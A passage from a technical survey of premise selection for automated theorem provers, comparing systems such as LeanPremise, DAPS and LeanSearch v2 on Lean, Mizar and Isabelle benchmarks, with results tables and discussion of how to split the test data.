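| Searching all premises | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| No negatives from the same file | 10.8% | 33.1% |
| BM25, accessible premises | 6.7% | 17.2% |

Recall@1 could not reach 100 per cent here because the steps that use premises use an average of 2.13. Recall@10 fell to 27.6 per cent on a separate test in which every proof used at least one premise that was absent from training.

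**LeanPremise.** A hammer has to finish a proof, so it needs more than the premises for the next step. Zhu and colleagues paired each proof state with all the premises in the theorem's proof, including those that tactics such as simp had added. They removed 479 basic facts of logic, such as "p and true" being equivalent to p. This left an average of 12.45 premises per state and 5.8 million training pairs. Pairing each state with only the premises used in the rest of the proof gave worse results.

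On 500 held-out Mathlib theorems, LeanPremise had a Recall@32 of 72.7 per cent. MePo, which uses only shared symbols, had 42.1 per cent, and ReProver, a retrained neural network, had 38.7 per cent. ReProver was at a disadvantage because it had learned to find premises for one proof step, while the test counted premises from the whole proof.

Zhu and colleagues then removed parts of their method one at a time, using a smaller version of the network and a different set of theorems.

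| Version | Recall@16 | Recall@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Mislabelled pairs left in the loss | 59.1% | 69.6% |
| Simpler data extraction | 57.5% | 66.8% |
| No random negatives | 51.8% | 59.5% |

Random negatives made the largest difference, raising recall by over ten points with no change in the network's design. Without them, the network trained only on premises that some proof uses, but most of its candidates at test time may be results that proofs rarely or never use.

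### What the networks have learned

A network can score well on such tasks without comparing the premise with the target. Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Graph Neural Network Representations of Logical Formulae with Subgraph Pooling*, cite earlier researchers' tests of this on HolStep. FormulaNet classified 90.3 per cent of steps correctly when given both the theorem and the step, and 90.0 per cent when given the step alone. The original HolStep network scored 83.0 per cent both ways. These networks had learned which steps tend to be useful in general, much as a selector based on popularity does. When Crouse and colleagues let the target and premise influence each other's embeddings, accuracy rose from 78.1 to 81.0 per cent on the Mizar data used for DeepMath, but stayed at 91.4 per cent on HolStep.

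The results for Isabelle suggest that the networks detect more than similar wording. Mikuła and colleagues ran the same test with OpenAI's general-purpose text embeddings, which had not been trained for this task, and proved 36.1 per cent of the problems. The figure was 30.6 per cent with BM25 and 59.5 per cent with Magnushammer, so most of the improvement over word matching came from training on proofs.

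But even a small network can learn many of these associations. A version of Magnushammer with one layer and under a million parameters proved 40.7 per cent of the theorems, compared with 57.0 per cent for a version with twelve layers and 86 million parameters. After training on only about 4,000 pairs, a pre-trained version proved 39.2 per cent and one without pre-training proved 16.8 per cent. Pre-training on mathematical text and code can therefore replace many examples from proofs. It helps much less when examples are plentiful, since with all 4.4 million pairs the pre-trained version proved 56.3 per cent and the other proved 53.0 per cent.

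In the few relevant tests, the names of symbols and theorems seem to contribute little. *Property Invariant Embedding for Automated Reasoning* (2019) describes a network that uses the structure of formulas but not the names of their symbols. It can still detect where a symbol recurs, because it receives a target and all its candidates together. Crouse and colleagues put its accuracy on the Mizar data at around 80 per cent, compared with 81.9 per cent for their own network in the same kind of test. The task was easy in one respect, because each target came with only about eight used and eight unused premises. A selector that wrongly accepted a fifth of the unused premises in a library of 33,000 would suggest about 6,600 of them.

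LeanPremise receives each premise's name, type and arguments, and any *docstring*, a short description an author can attach to a result. Zhu and colleagues kept the name because removing it did not improve results in preliminary tests. They did not test types or docstrings separately. Their simpler data extraction lowered recall by about four to five points, but it combined three changes: it printed statements in Lean's ordinary abbreviated notation, kept the 479 basic facts, and ignored some premises of simp and similar tactics.

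Definitions can help a network choose useful premises. In the Mizar data used for DeepMath, 60.3 per cent of words occur fewer than ten times, too few for a network to learn much about them. Alemi and colleagues therefore represented each symbol by an embedding of the statement that defines it. The theorem prover E proved 66.4 per cent of the test theorems using this network's ranking of premises, and 64.0 per cent using the ranking from a network that learned each symbol's vector from its occurrences.

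Relevance also depends on what will use the premise, so a score that ignores the prover has to average over provers that need different premises. Mikuła and colleagues gave one version of Magnushammer the name of the Isabelle tactic along with the proof state. With lists of at most four premises, this version proved 33.8 per cent of problems, compared with 27.7 per cent for the version without the name. With lists of up to 256, the two versions were almost equal, at 55.6 and 56.2 per cent. The tactic's name thus mainly helped the network to put the right premises first.

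In one example, LeanPremise used its scores to rank 32 suggested premises for the theorem that y is associated with gcd(x, y), the greatest common divisor of x and y, if and only if y divides x. Two elements are *associated* if each divides the other, like 3 and −3. All 32 suggestions are about divisibility, common divisors or associated elements. The hammer used seven of them in its proof, the highest ranked 1st and the lowest 18th, and two of the seven do not appear in the human proof. The mirror image of the target, that x is associated with gcd(x, y) if and only if x divides y, ranked only 20th, although few statements could be closer to the target in wording. The network had evidently learned to give higher scores to the basic facts that proofs in this area use. Many of the other 25 suggestions are true and on the right subject but don't help prove this theorem.

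### Lemmas that look relevant but do not apply

A lemma helps a proof only if its hypotheses can be met and its conclusion brings the proof closer to its goal. Similarity is weak evidence for the first condition. Consider the statement

R ∩ (dom R × dom R) = R,

which differs from RELAT_1:8 in one symbol. XBOOLE_1:28 still looks like the right lemma, because its conclusion has the right form. But its hypothesis would now require R ⊆ dom R × dom R. This is false if R contains only the pair (1, 2), and so is the statement. An encoder would probably give the lemma almost the same score for both targets.

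In a formal library, the prover has to establish a lemma's hypotheses before using it, so a bad suggestion only wastes time. A language model that writes proofs in ordinary language has no such check, and may use a lemma's conclusion without noticing that its hypotheses fail. In *Reliable Use of Lemmas via Eligibility Reasoning and Section-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge separately whether a lemma's hypotheses hold and whether its conclusion would help. Their method, RULES, gives the model a statement and a lemma. The model reasons about the hypotheses and answers true or false, then does the same for the conclusion. The lemma counts as useful only if both answers are true.

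RULES uses reinforcement learning. The model answers each question eight times, and training makes the better answers more likely. Usually only the correct final verdict is known, but for some questions the correct answer about the hypotheses is known too. If the model is right about the hypotheses but gets the verdict wrong, the mistake must be in its judgement of the conclusion, so training penalises only that part of the text.

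These questions come from theorems that another language model had edited slightly so that a lemma from the original proof no longer applied. Xu and colleagues labelled only the hypotheses in these cases. They argue that whether a conclusion helps depends on the strategy of the proof, so labels for conclusions would be expensive and unreliable.

They tested four small open models on 839 such pairs, made from a different collection of theorems. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

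| Model | Before training | Trained on the verdict alone | RULES |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-1.5B (unrelated to the 2016 selector) | 24.0 | 35.6 | 47.0 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 47.6 | 46.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B | 71.9 | 81.2 | 87.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 89.2 | 80.9 | 90.9 |

Since no lemma in this test applies, a model that rejected every lemma would score 100 per cent, so the scores need to be read alongside accuracy on ordinary pairs. Llama's 89.2 per cent before training may partly reflect a tendency to reject lemmas, because it judged only 52 to 75 per cent of ordinary pairs correctly. RULES raised accuracy on ordinary pairs to 86–94 per cent for Llama and from 56–72 to 81–93 per cent for Qwen, so these two models did not simply learn to reject every lemma.

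When Qwen was trained without the edited theorems, its accuracy on ordinary pairs was 82 to 94 per cent, slightly higher than when it was trained with them. Its accuracy on the edited theorems fell from 71.9 per cent before any training to 19.1 per cent. The unused lemmas in ordinary data are probably mostly about other subjects, so a model can do well on that data by accepting any lemma on the theorem's subject. Selectors learn from much the same kind of data, and one of the four collections in this study was the Isabelle data from Magnushammer.

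In one example, the statement concerned a metric (a way of measuring lengths) on a group of matrices. The metric was left-invariant, meaning that multiplying on the left by a group element preserves lengths, but the lemma required a bi-invariant metric, for which multiplying on either side preserves them. The untrained model accepted the lemma, and the model trained with RULES rejected it because of this difference.

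Judging lemmas better did not reliably help the models solve problems. Qwen's score on slightly altered competition problems rose from 59.5 to 62.4 per cent, but Llama's fell from 38.7 to 36.9, and results on other tests were mixed. Xu and colleagues suggest that a model that judges lemmas less strictly sometimes reaches the right answer through one that doesn't apply, and that stricter judgement removes these successes.

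## Premises that are useful only together

To apply a lemma, a prover must first establish the lemma's hypotheses, often by using another lemma. For example, XBOOLE_1:28 gives X ∩ Y = X only if X ⊆ Y. In the proof of RELAT_1:8, that inclusion comes from RELAT_1:7. How useful each lemma is therefore depends on whether the prover also has the other.

### Complements and substitutes

Suppose a prover can prove RELAT_1:8 one time in ten from the definitions of relation, domain and range alone. The table gives invented probabilities of success when the prover also receives one or both lemmas.

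| | Without XBOOLE_1:28 | With XBOOLE_1:28 |
|---|---|---|
| Without RELAT_1:7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| With RELAT_1:7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

These two lemmas are *complements*. Each has a usefulness of 0 without the other and 0.8 with it.

Now suppose the prover already has RELAT_1:7, and the library also contains a variant of XBOOLE_1:28 with Y ∩ X in place of X ∩ Y.

| | Without the variant | With the variant |
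|---|---|---|
| Without XBOOLE_1:28 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| With XBOOLE_1:28 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

XBOOLE_1:28 and its variant are *substitutes*. Each has a usefulness of 0.8 if the prover lacks the other, and 0 if it doesn't.

One number can distinguish the two cases. Let S be the premises the prover already has, and P(S) its chance of proving the target from them. The *interaction* of p and q is

I(p, q | S) = P(S ∪ {p, q}) − P(S ∪ {p}) − P(S ∪ {q}) + P(S).

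This is how much the usefulness of p changes when the prover receives q. It is +0.8 for the complements and −0.8 for the substitutes.

Most selectors, including the one Zhu and colleagues built, ignore interactions because they score each premise separately. They return the k premises with the highest scores, which in effect treats the value of a list as the sum of the values of its members. That would be correct only if every interaction were 0. *DAPS* raises a similar objection and trains on all the premises of a proof as a group, but it still ranks candidates by their separate scores.

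Better scores cannot fully solve this problem. In the earlier example, a prover succeeds nine times in ten with A and B together, and six times in ten with C alone. The best list of one premise is C, and the best list of two is A and B. A ranking that starts with C cannot have A and B in its first two places, so no ranking gives the best list at both lengths.

A longer list can hold A, B and C, which is one reason hammers send provers dozens of premises. But the extra premises can also prevent a proof. *Stateful Premise Selection by Recurrent Neural Networks* gives an example from Mizar, the theorem that (x, y) ∈ {z} × Y if and only if x = z and y ∈ Y. A selector that scored premises separately ranked these five highest:

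1. x ∈ {y} if and only if x = y.
2. {x, x} = {x}.
3. {x, x, y} = {x, y}.
4. {x, x, y, z} = {x, y, z}.
5. (x, y) ∈ X × Y if and only if x ∈ X and y ∈ Y.

The rule for pairs, at the bottom of this list, turns the left side of the theorem into "x ∈ {z} and y ∈ Y", and the rule at the top then turns x ∈ {z} into x = z. The prover E found a proof when given these two rules and {x, x} = {x}. It found none when given the first five suggestions, even though they include all three premises and so have perfect recall for this proof. Piotrowski and Urban report that E got stuck on the three very similar facts about repeated elements, even with more time.

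### Choosing premises one after another

A selector can take interactions into account by choosing premises in sequence, with each choice depending on the earlier ones. The probability it gives to a list p₁, …, pₘ for the target t is then

P(p₁, …, pₘ | t) = P(p₁ | t) · P(p₂ | t, p₁) · … · P(pₘ | t, p₁, …, pₘ₋₁).

Suppose that 40 per cent of proofs of theorems like the target use premises F and G, 30 per cent use H and J, and 30 per cent use H and K. The probability that a proof uses a given premise is then 0.6 for H, 0.4 each for F and G, and 0.3 each for J and K. Ranking the premises by these probabilities puts H first and F and G tied for second, but no proof uses H with either F or G.

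A sequential selector gives F and G a probability of 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, because G always follows F. It gives H and J a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and H and K the same. If it took the most probable premise at each step, it would start with H and miss F and G, the most probable pair. *Beam search* reduces this risk by keeping several unfinished lists at each step. If it kept two lists, it would start one with F and the other with H, and would find F and G.

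Piotrowski and Urban did this with a recurrent neural network designed to translate between languages. The network reads the target symbol by symbol, then outputs premise names one at a time. After each name it updates its *state*, a list of numbers that influences the next choice. It can therefore learn that one fact about repeated elements makes another less useful. Beam search produced ten lists of premises for each target.

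The premises of a proof form a set, but the network has to be trained on them in some order. When it was trained on one random order for each proof, the prover E proved 25 per cent of 310 held-out Mizar theorems from the network's lists of premises. With up to a hundred random orders for each proof, E proved only 10 per cent, probably because the training examples contradicted each other. An order based on E's proofs gave 29 per cent. Piotrowski and Urban then added 46,094 intermediate steps from known proofs as if they were theorems, and the share rose to 40 per cent.

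They compared the network with gradient-boosted trees, which ATPboost uses and which score each premise separately. For each of the network's lists, they took the same number of premises from the top of the trees' ranking. E ran for up to ten seconds on each list and once more on all the suggested premises together. In the table, coverage is the share of the premises in a theorem's known proofs that appear in at least one list.

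| Training examples | Network: coverage | Network: proved | Trees: coverage | Trees: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known proofs | 46% | 29% | 56% | 25% |
| Proofs with rare premises repeated | 48% | 31% | 61% | 30% |
| Intermediate steps added | 51% | 40% | 51% | 27% |
| Both changes | 47% | 39% | 51% | 31% |

The trees' coverage was at least as high in every row, but the network's lists led to more proofs. One possible reason is that the premises within each of the network's lists fit together better. Another is that the network's lists contain ten different ideas for a proof, whereas the trees' lists are shorter and longer pieces of one ranking, so a few misleading premises at the top may spoil every attempt. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, though Piotrowski and Urban stress the variety of the lists. Over all the runs in the table, E proved 46 theorems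 only with the network's suggestions and 21 only with the trees'.

The network identified premises only by name, so it could not use their statements or select any that were absent from its training data. *Graph Sequence Learning for Premise Selection* (Holden and Korovin, 2023) used a graph neural network to encode the target and the available premises, and a recurrent network to output a list of premises. On an extended version of the DeepMath data, this method combined with SInE solved 17.7 per cent more problems than the baseline. The recurrent network's lists were short and SInE added a broader selection of premises, so only part of the improvement came from the sequential method.

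### Scoring the candidates together

The graph neural network that Jakubův and colleagues used on Mizar places the target and 512 candidates from k-NN in a single graph, rather than building a list step by step. The graph has nodes for formulas, their parts and their symbols. Information passes repeatedly along the connections, so one candidate's score can depend on the others. For RELAT_1:8, the node for ⊆ would connect RELAT_1:7 with XBOOLE_1:28, although ⊆ doesn't occur in the target.

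This network raised the number of solved problems from 870 with k-NN to 1,089, or from 30 to 38 per cent of the development problems. However, some of its ranking scores were lower, including the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen used premise ranks above a randomly chosen unused one.

| Selector | Known premises in the first 100 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, best features | 83.6% | 92.2% |
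| Naive Bayes, best features | 88.3% | 94.9% |
| Graph network | 87.4% | 88.5% |

Jakubův and colleagues caution that they give the network's figures "only for completeness", because in practice they use it with a score threshold and fewer premises. The prover receives every candidate that scores above a fixed value, −1 in the most successful version, so some targets get longer lists than others. The AUC measures the whole ranking, including candidates ranked far too low to reach the prover. The network also ranks only the 512 candidates from k-NN, which may have lowered its AUC if k-NN missed premises that were used in the proofs.

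The rise from 870 to 1,089 also does not measure the value of considering premises together, because the network learned from the text of the premises, which k-NN treats only as labels, and was trained to correct k-NN's mistakes. Gradient-boosted trees are a closer comparison, because they reranked the same 512 candidates but scored each one separately. The network outperformed them too, though Jakubův and colleagues suspect that the trees fitted the training data too closely.

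A good selection can also replace one set of premises with another. One Mizar theorem concerns prime numbers m and n. If m divides the nth Fibonacci number Fₙ, then it divides no earlier one. The proof in the library uses induction and takes 122 lines, and provers have not managed to reproduce it. But a selector found an earlier lemma,

gcd(Fₖ, Fₙ) = F_gcd(k, n).

Suppose m also divided Fₖ for some positive k < n. Since n is prime, gcd(k, n) = 1, so m would divide F₁ = 1, which is impossible. The lemma makes the induction unnecessary, but it is not enough by itself, because the automatic proof uses 32 Mizar facts.

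### Three lemmas about one polynomial

*LeanSearch v2* gives an example with three complements. The target is that, for every prime p, the polynomial (xᵖ − 1)/(x − 1) is irreducible over the integers, meaning it is not a product of two non-constant polynomials with integer coefficients. For p = 5, the polynomial is x⁴ + x³ + x² + x + 1. The exponent has to be prime. With exponent 4, for example, the polynomial factors, since (x⁴ − 1)/(x − 1) = x³ + x² + x + 1 = (x + 1)(x² + 1).

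A short proof uses *cyclotomic polynomials*. The roots of the nth one, Φₙ, are the complex numbers whose nth power is 1 and whose smaller positive powers are not. For instance, Φ₄ = x² + 1, with roots i and −i. The proof needs three lemmas from different parts of Mathlib:

- geom_sum_mul: (1 + x + … + xⁿ⁻¹)(x − 1) = xⁿ − 1.
- Polynomial.cyclotomic_prime: Φₚ = 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹ if p is prime.
- Polynomial.cyclotomic.irreducible: Φₙ is irreducible over the integers for every n > 0.

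The identity shows that the quotient in the target is 1 + x + … + xᵖ⁻¹. The lemma about primes identifies this sum as Φₚ, and the last lemma shows that Φₚ is irreducible. If any of the three is missing, the argument has a gap.

Even a selector that scored pairs of premises could miss this. Suppose the prover knows no other proof and lacks the lemma about irreducibility. It then fails whether it has both, one or neither of the other two lemmas, so their interaction is 0. Those two lemmas help only when the prover also has the third.

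Cyclotomic polynomials do not appear in the problem. A filter based on symbols might find the lemma about irreducibility through the word "irreducible", and then find the lemma about primes through "cyclotomic". But it would first have to pick the irreducibility lemma out from everything else in Mathlib about irreducible polynomials. Someone who knows the proof would search for cyclotomic polynomials from the start.

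The usual textbook proof takes another route. It replaces x by x + 1, which for p = 5 gives

x⁴ + 5x³ + 10x² + 10x + 5.

By Eisenstein's criterion, a polynomial with leading coefficient 1 is irreducible if some prime divides all its other coefficients and the square of that prime doesn't divide the constant term. Here the other coefficients are 5, 10, 10 and 5, which are all divisible by 5, and the constant term, 5, isn't divisible by 25. The criterion and these facts about the coefficients are complements, and together they can replace the lemmas about cyclotomic polynomials. A list with only Eisenstein's criterion and the irreducibility of Φₙ would include the main result used in each proof but might not be enough to complete either proof.

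### A benchmark for complete routes

MathlibMPR, the benchmark that accompanies *LeanSearch v2*, tests whether a system can find all the main premises of a proof. Its 69 theorems come from recent additions to Mathlib. For each theorem, experts identified the key steps of the proof and the library results behind them. They put interchangeable results into one *premise group*, so the results within a group are substitutes and the groups are complements. Each theorem has between one and eight groups, averaging 2.96. For some theorems, the experts also described a different *route*, another set of groups that leads to a proof.

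One theorem in probability theory is about simulating a random choice from a space Y using a uniformly random number between 0 and 1. The proof first reduces the problem to the case where Y is the interval from 0 to 1, and the lemmas that construct the simulation don't apply without this reduction. A theorem in category theory has an elegant proof that uses sheaves, but Mathlib lacks much of the necessary theory, so the person who contributed the theorem used an elementary argument instead. Mathlib's existing results about sheaves are of little use for proving this theorem without the missing ones.

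The benchmark uses two measures. *Group recall* is the share of premise groups with at least one member in the first k suggestions. *Route coverage* is stricter. The first k suggestions S_k cover a route R if

S_k ∩ G is non-empty for every group G in R,

and a theorem counts as covered if S_k covers at least one of its routes. If the cyclotomic proof were the only route, a list with two of its three lemmas would have a group recall of 2/3 and a route coverage of 0.

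### Sketching a proof before searching

The reasoning mode of LeanSearch v2 plans a proof and then looks for premises that fit the plan:

1. **Sketch.** A language model outlines a proof and writes a search query for each step, without having to name any Mathlib lemma.
2. **Retrieve.** The search engine returns candidates for each query, and another model keeps only those that would help with the step. It may keep none.
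3. **Reflect.** A model judges whether the remaining results can support the whole sketch. If they cannot, it explains which steps failed and the system writes a new sketch, up to three times.

The sketch lets the system search for a premise that makes sense only as part of a particular proof. If the search finds nothing, the library may lack results needed for the planned proof. A selector that always returns k premises can't reveal this.

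The system then combines the lists for the different steps. A result at rank i in a list gets 1/log₂(i + 1) points, the same discount as in nDCG, and its score is the sum of its points across all the lists. A lemma that ranks first for one step and third for another scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The model accepted a sketch for 46 of the 69 theorems, 29 of them at the first attempt, 11 after one revision and 6 after two. For the other 23, the system used the results from its last sketches.

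The table compares this method with three premise selectors for Lean and with DIVER, a general search system that, like this method, uses language models to interpret queries and rank results.

| System | Group recall, first 10 | Route coverage, first 10 | Route coverage, first 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeanSearch v2 | 46.1% | 30.4% | 43.5% |
| DIVER | 38.0% | 24.6% | 37.7% |
| LeanStateSearch | 9.3% | 2.9% | 13.0% |
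| ReProver | 5.5% | 1.4% | 4.3% |
| LeanPremise | 4.8% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

With ten suggestions, LeanSearch v2 covered a complete route to a proof for 21 theorems, DIVER for 17, and the best premise selector, LeanStateSearch, for two. A prover also completed more proofs with suggestions from LeanSearch v2 than with suggestions from other search tools.

The large gap between LeanSearch v2 and the premise selectors is partly due to how they were tested. *LeanSearch v2* attributes it to scope, because the selectors look for premises that advance the current proof state, not for those of a whole proof. LeanPremise was trained on all the premises of each proof, so this explanation fits it less well, but those premises included routine ones, which the benchmark doesn't count. The selectors received only the formal proof state, without the ordinary-language description that the other systems used,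 and each searched its own collection of premises. They also needed far less computation than LeanSearch v2, which cost about $1.10 per theorem. DIVER is therefore the fairer comparison, and its route coverage differs from that of LeanSearch v2 by four theorems.

Counting alternative routes made little difference to these results. With ten suggestions, LeanSearch v2 covers 21 theorems when alternatives count and 20 when only the original proof does. However, the experts described alternatives for only some of the theorems, so other valid routes may still count as failures.

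LeanGraphSearch, which follows dependencies from results that resemble the query, covered slightly more routes than LeanSearch v2 when Xu and colleagues tested both with newer language models. Averaged over two of those models, LeanGraphSearch covered a complete route for 42.8 per cent of theorems with 20 suggestions, compared with 39.1 per cent for LeanSearch v2. With 50 suggestions, the figures were 44.2 and 41.3 per cent. These differences amount to only two or three theorems.

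With ten suggestions, LeanGraphSearch had a lower group recall than LeanSearch v2, 47.0 compared with 48.2 per cent, but covered more complete routes. A system can gain on one measure and lose on the other because finding a group completes a route only when the list already has the rest of it. One theorem about angles needs two premises: that points on the same side of a line give oriented angles of the same sign, and that an ordinary angle is the absolute value of the oriented one. LeanSearch v2 ranked them 1st and 7th, and LeanGraphSearch ranked them 1st and 4th, so only LeanGraphSearch had the complete route in its first five suggestions.

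## Whether learned relevance carries over to unfamiliar mathematics

In most experiments so far, researchers trained a selector on one part of a library and tested it on another part of the same library. A selector can do well on such a test because it has learned some mathematics, for example that proofs about intersections often use the fact that one set contains the other. It can also do well because it has learned the habits of the library's authors, such as which lemmas the author of a certain file often cites.

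These two explanations predict different results on unfamiliar material. A selector that has learned mathematics should identify a useful premise from its statement, even if no earlier proof uses it. It should also do about as well on new files as on familiar ones, and still work on competition problems. A selector that has learned habits should miss such premises, do worse on new files and fail on problems in a different style. But unfamiliar targets may also be harder, so a fall in recall is good evidence of memorised habits only if it is larger than the fall for a method that involves no learning.

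### Ways of dividing a library

Yang and colleagues warn that choosing test theorems at random makes provers look better than they are, because libraries contain many groups of nearly identical theorems. They give the example of two theorems in Mathlib, (a′b)′ = b′a and (ab′)′ = ba′, where a′ is the conjugate of a quaternion a. Both have the same proof, which uses (ab)′ = b′a′ and (a′)′ = a. If one is in the training data and the other is in the test, a prover can copy the proof.

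Data splits can overlap even more when the data consists of proof states. *Reap* (2026), which describes a proof-search system for Lean, divides its data by proof state, so all the premises recorded for one state stay together. Two steps of the same proof can still end up in different splits.

Stricter divisions remove some of this overlap.

| How the test is chosen | What is unfamiliar | What a good score can show |
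|---|---|---|
| Random theorems | the target | the selector works when it has seen similar theorems |
| Theorems with an unused premise | the target and at least one premise | it can recognise a useful premise that no training proof uses |
| Whole files | the target and everything around it | it doesn't rely on theorems from the same file |
| A later version of the library | targets, premises and often symbols | it can handle concepts that people added after training |

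### Premises that no training proof uses

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested ReProver on theorems whose proofs each use at least one premise never used in the training proofs. They trained a separate version for this test and compared it with the version they tested on random theorems.

| Method | Measure | Random theorems | Theorems with an unused premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (counts shared words) | Recall@10 | 17.2% | 15.5% |
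| ReProver | Recall@10 | 38.4% | 27.6% |
| tidy (fixed rules, no learning) | theorems proved | 23.8% | 5.3% |
| ReProver | theorems proved | 51.2% | 26.3% |

ReProver's recall fell by more than a quarter on the harder test, while the recall of BM25, which is not trained, fell by a tenth. If ReProver's recall had also fallen by a tenth, it would have been about 35 per cent. This suggests that some of its success on random theorems came from memorizing which premises proofs use. Its recall on the harder test was still well above that of BM25.

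The fall in proofs is weaker evidence of memorisation, because the tactic tidy, which has no training data, also found over three quarters fewer proofs. The theorems in this test must therefore be much harder to prove.

On a second version of the benchmark, for Lean 4, ReProver's Recall@10 fell only from 34.7 to 32.1 per cent, although the share of theorems it proved fell from 48.6 to 19.9 per cent. Both versions require only one premise in each proof to be new. The recall figures average over new and familiar premises, so ReProver's recall for the new ones alone may be much lower.

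### Describing a premise by its neighbours

A premise that few proofs use gives a selector little to learn from, but its neighbours in the dependency graph may be familiar. DAPS, the selector that Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built for Lean, uses this idea. It computes the embedding of a premise in four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the premise's name, statement, docstring and proof into a vector. Chen and colleagues train this encoder first, with the same loss as LeanPremise, and then keep it fixed.
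2. DAPS collects the results up to two arrows away from the premise, in either direction, and takes a random sample of up to 300.
3. A small network scores the sample and keeps the 64 best neighbours.
4. Another network combines the text vectors of the premise and these neighbours with further information about each of them: what kind of declaration it is, how far it is from the premise, where it stands in the local graph, and how many arrows enter and leave it.

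The loss treats the premises of a proof as a group. Let P be the set of premises that the proof of a target uses, N a set of unused results, and s(p) the cosine between the target and p. With temperature τ, the loss is

L = −(1/|P|) Σ ln [ exp(s(p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(r)/τ) ],

where the first sum runs over all p in P and the second over all r in P and N together. The used premises therefore compete with each other as well as with the unused ones, and the loss is lowest when they all score equally well.

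Suppose a proof uses two premises, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, and the only unused result has a cosine of 0. With τ = 0.1, the group loss is 1.13. Raising the lower cosine to 0.8 would reduce the loss to 0.69, about the minimum for two premises. The contrastive loss in LeanPremise compares each used premise only with unused ones, so its average is already below 0.01 at the original cosines, and training has almost nothing left to correct.

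For each target, DAPS takes up to 30 unused results that appear earlier in the same file or are imported, 30 from the whole library, and 1,500 from other targets in the batch.

### New files and new projects

Chen and colleagues tested DAPS on four benchmarks. They retrained ReProver and LeanPremise on the same Mathlib data and used MePo, which relies only on symbols, without modification. The table shows Recall@16.

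| Benchmark | Targets | MePo | ReProver | LeanPremise | DAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib4-Random | 1,000 random declarations | 14.14% | 26.97% | 61.13% | 66.01% |
| Mathlib4-Heldout | 1,000 declarations from files left out of training | 7.98% | 32.32% | 67.33% | 78.74% |
| DAPS-Collection | 1,000 competition-style and synthetic problems | 0.53% | 0.75% | 1.98% | 13.84% |
| DAPS-Blueprint | 236 results from research projects | – | 25.37% | 31.36% | 42.21% |

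All three neural selectors did better on the held-out files than on random theorems, whereas they should have done worse if they relied on having seen theorems from the target's file. Part of the reason may be that the held-out targets have fewer recorded dependencies (about seven each compared with nine, by a rough calculation from precision and recall), so a list of sixteen can more often include them all. But the held-out targets weren't easier in every way, since MePo's recall fell by almost half. The sample is also narrow, because 1,000 declarations fill only about 25 files of average size. These results are reasonable evidence against a heavy reliance on neighbouring theorems, but they cannot be used to estimate the size of the effect.

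One held-out theorem states that if a < b and c < d, then a + c < b + d. DAPS found all six recorded dependencies in its first eleven suggestions, including the two lemmas about adding the same number to both sides of an inequality. LeanPremise found none in its first 32, and most of its top suggestions came from functional analysis.

DAPS may have had an unfair advantage on Mathlib, because the neighbours of a premise include results that cite it. If the graph still contained the arrows from the test theorems, a test theorem could appear among the neighbours of the premises that DAPS had to find for it. Chen and colleagues left the test files out of training, but they do not mention removing these arrows. Petrovčič and colleagues avoided this problem in their graph network by leaving out all references from inside proofs, though they tested it only on randomly chosen theorems.

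The Blueprint benchmark also gives DAPS an advantage. Chen and colleagues split the 53 projects between training and testing by individual result, so DAPS had trained on other results from the same projects, while LeanPremise and ReProver had trained only on Mathlib. They chose this split because a few projects contain most of the results, so a test on whole projects would have depended on which projects were chosen.

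Zhu and colleagues trained the premise selector LeanPremise on Mathlib and tested their hammer on six whole Lean projects outside Mathlib, where the accessible results include lemmas absent from the selector's training data. The table shows the share of theorems proved.

| Premises given to the hammer | Mathlib | Six other projects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| LeanPremise's suggestions | 30.1% | 20.7% |
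| Recorded dependencies | 41.0% | 26.1% |

Zhu and colleagues compare the last two rows. With LeanPremise, the hammer proved 79.4 per cent as many theorems as with the recorded dependencies on the new projects, and 73.5 per cent as many on Mathlib. This comparison overstates how well LeanPremise did on the new projects, because the hammer proved many of their theorems with no premises. A fairer measure is how much of the gap between no premises and the recorded ones LeanPremise closed, which was 52 per cent on the new projects and 55 per cent on Mathlib. By that measure, its performance carried over almost completely. The gains varied widely between projects, though. Suggestions raised the share of theorems proved from 6 to 24 per cent in a project on matroids, but left it at 38 per cent in one on logic.

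### Competition problems

The competition-style benchmark has a different kind of target but still takes its premises from Mathlib. LeanPremise almost stopped working on it. The precision figures imply that a list of sixteen suggestions contains an average of about four recorded dependencies for DAPS and about 0.5 for LeanPremise. Each problem has roughly thirty recorded dependencies, so even a perfect list of sixteen would reach a recall of only about 50 per cent.

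The problems are not in Mathlib and have no arrows in its graph, so DAPS cannot have found their premises through arrows from the targets. But many of the premises it found are of little interest. One target is the formula

cos(x − y) = cos x cos y + sin x sin y.

DAPS's first ten suggestions are all *instances*, records that a type has a certain structure (for example, that the real numbers form a ring). Lean normally finds instances without help. Two of the ten, the instances for addition and subtraction, count as correct because the stored proof refers to them. LeanPremise's first ten include the cosine and sine functions and the formula for cos(x + y). The target follows from this formula by replacing y with −y, but the formula counts as wrong because the stored proof doesn't use it. In the first 32 suggestions, DAPS found four of the sixteen recorded dependencies and LeanPremise found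 three.

The recorded dependencies for this formula also include the transitivity of "<", which has nothing to do with cosines. That fact and several others from the cosine formula's list also appear in the list for a problem about remainders after division by 5. An automatic tactic probably put them in both proofs. A selector can score well on this benchmark by predicting routine facts like these.

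Chen and colleagues' ablations, which changed one or more parts of DAPS, support this reading. The table shows Recall@32 from single runs, with the retrained LeanPremise for comparison.

| Version | Random theorems | Held-out files | Competition style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DAPS | 79.6% | 89.3% | 24.4% |
| Contrastive loss with one used premise at a time | 56.5% | 56.0% | 15.3% |
| Text encoder alone | 56.3% | 43.9% | 5.5% |
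| Random graph instead of the real one | 28.9% | 32.6% | 6.8% |
| Neighbours one arrow away, chosen at random | 46.7% | 44.5% | 15.0% |
| Random neighbours, only theorems, lemmas and definitions | 23.4% | 25.0% | 0.7% |
| LeanPremise | 74.0% | 77.8% | 3.2% |

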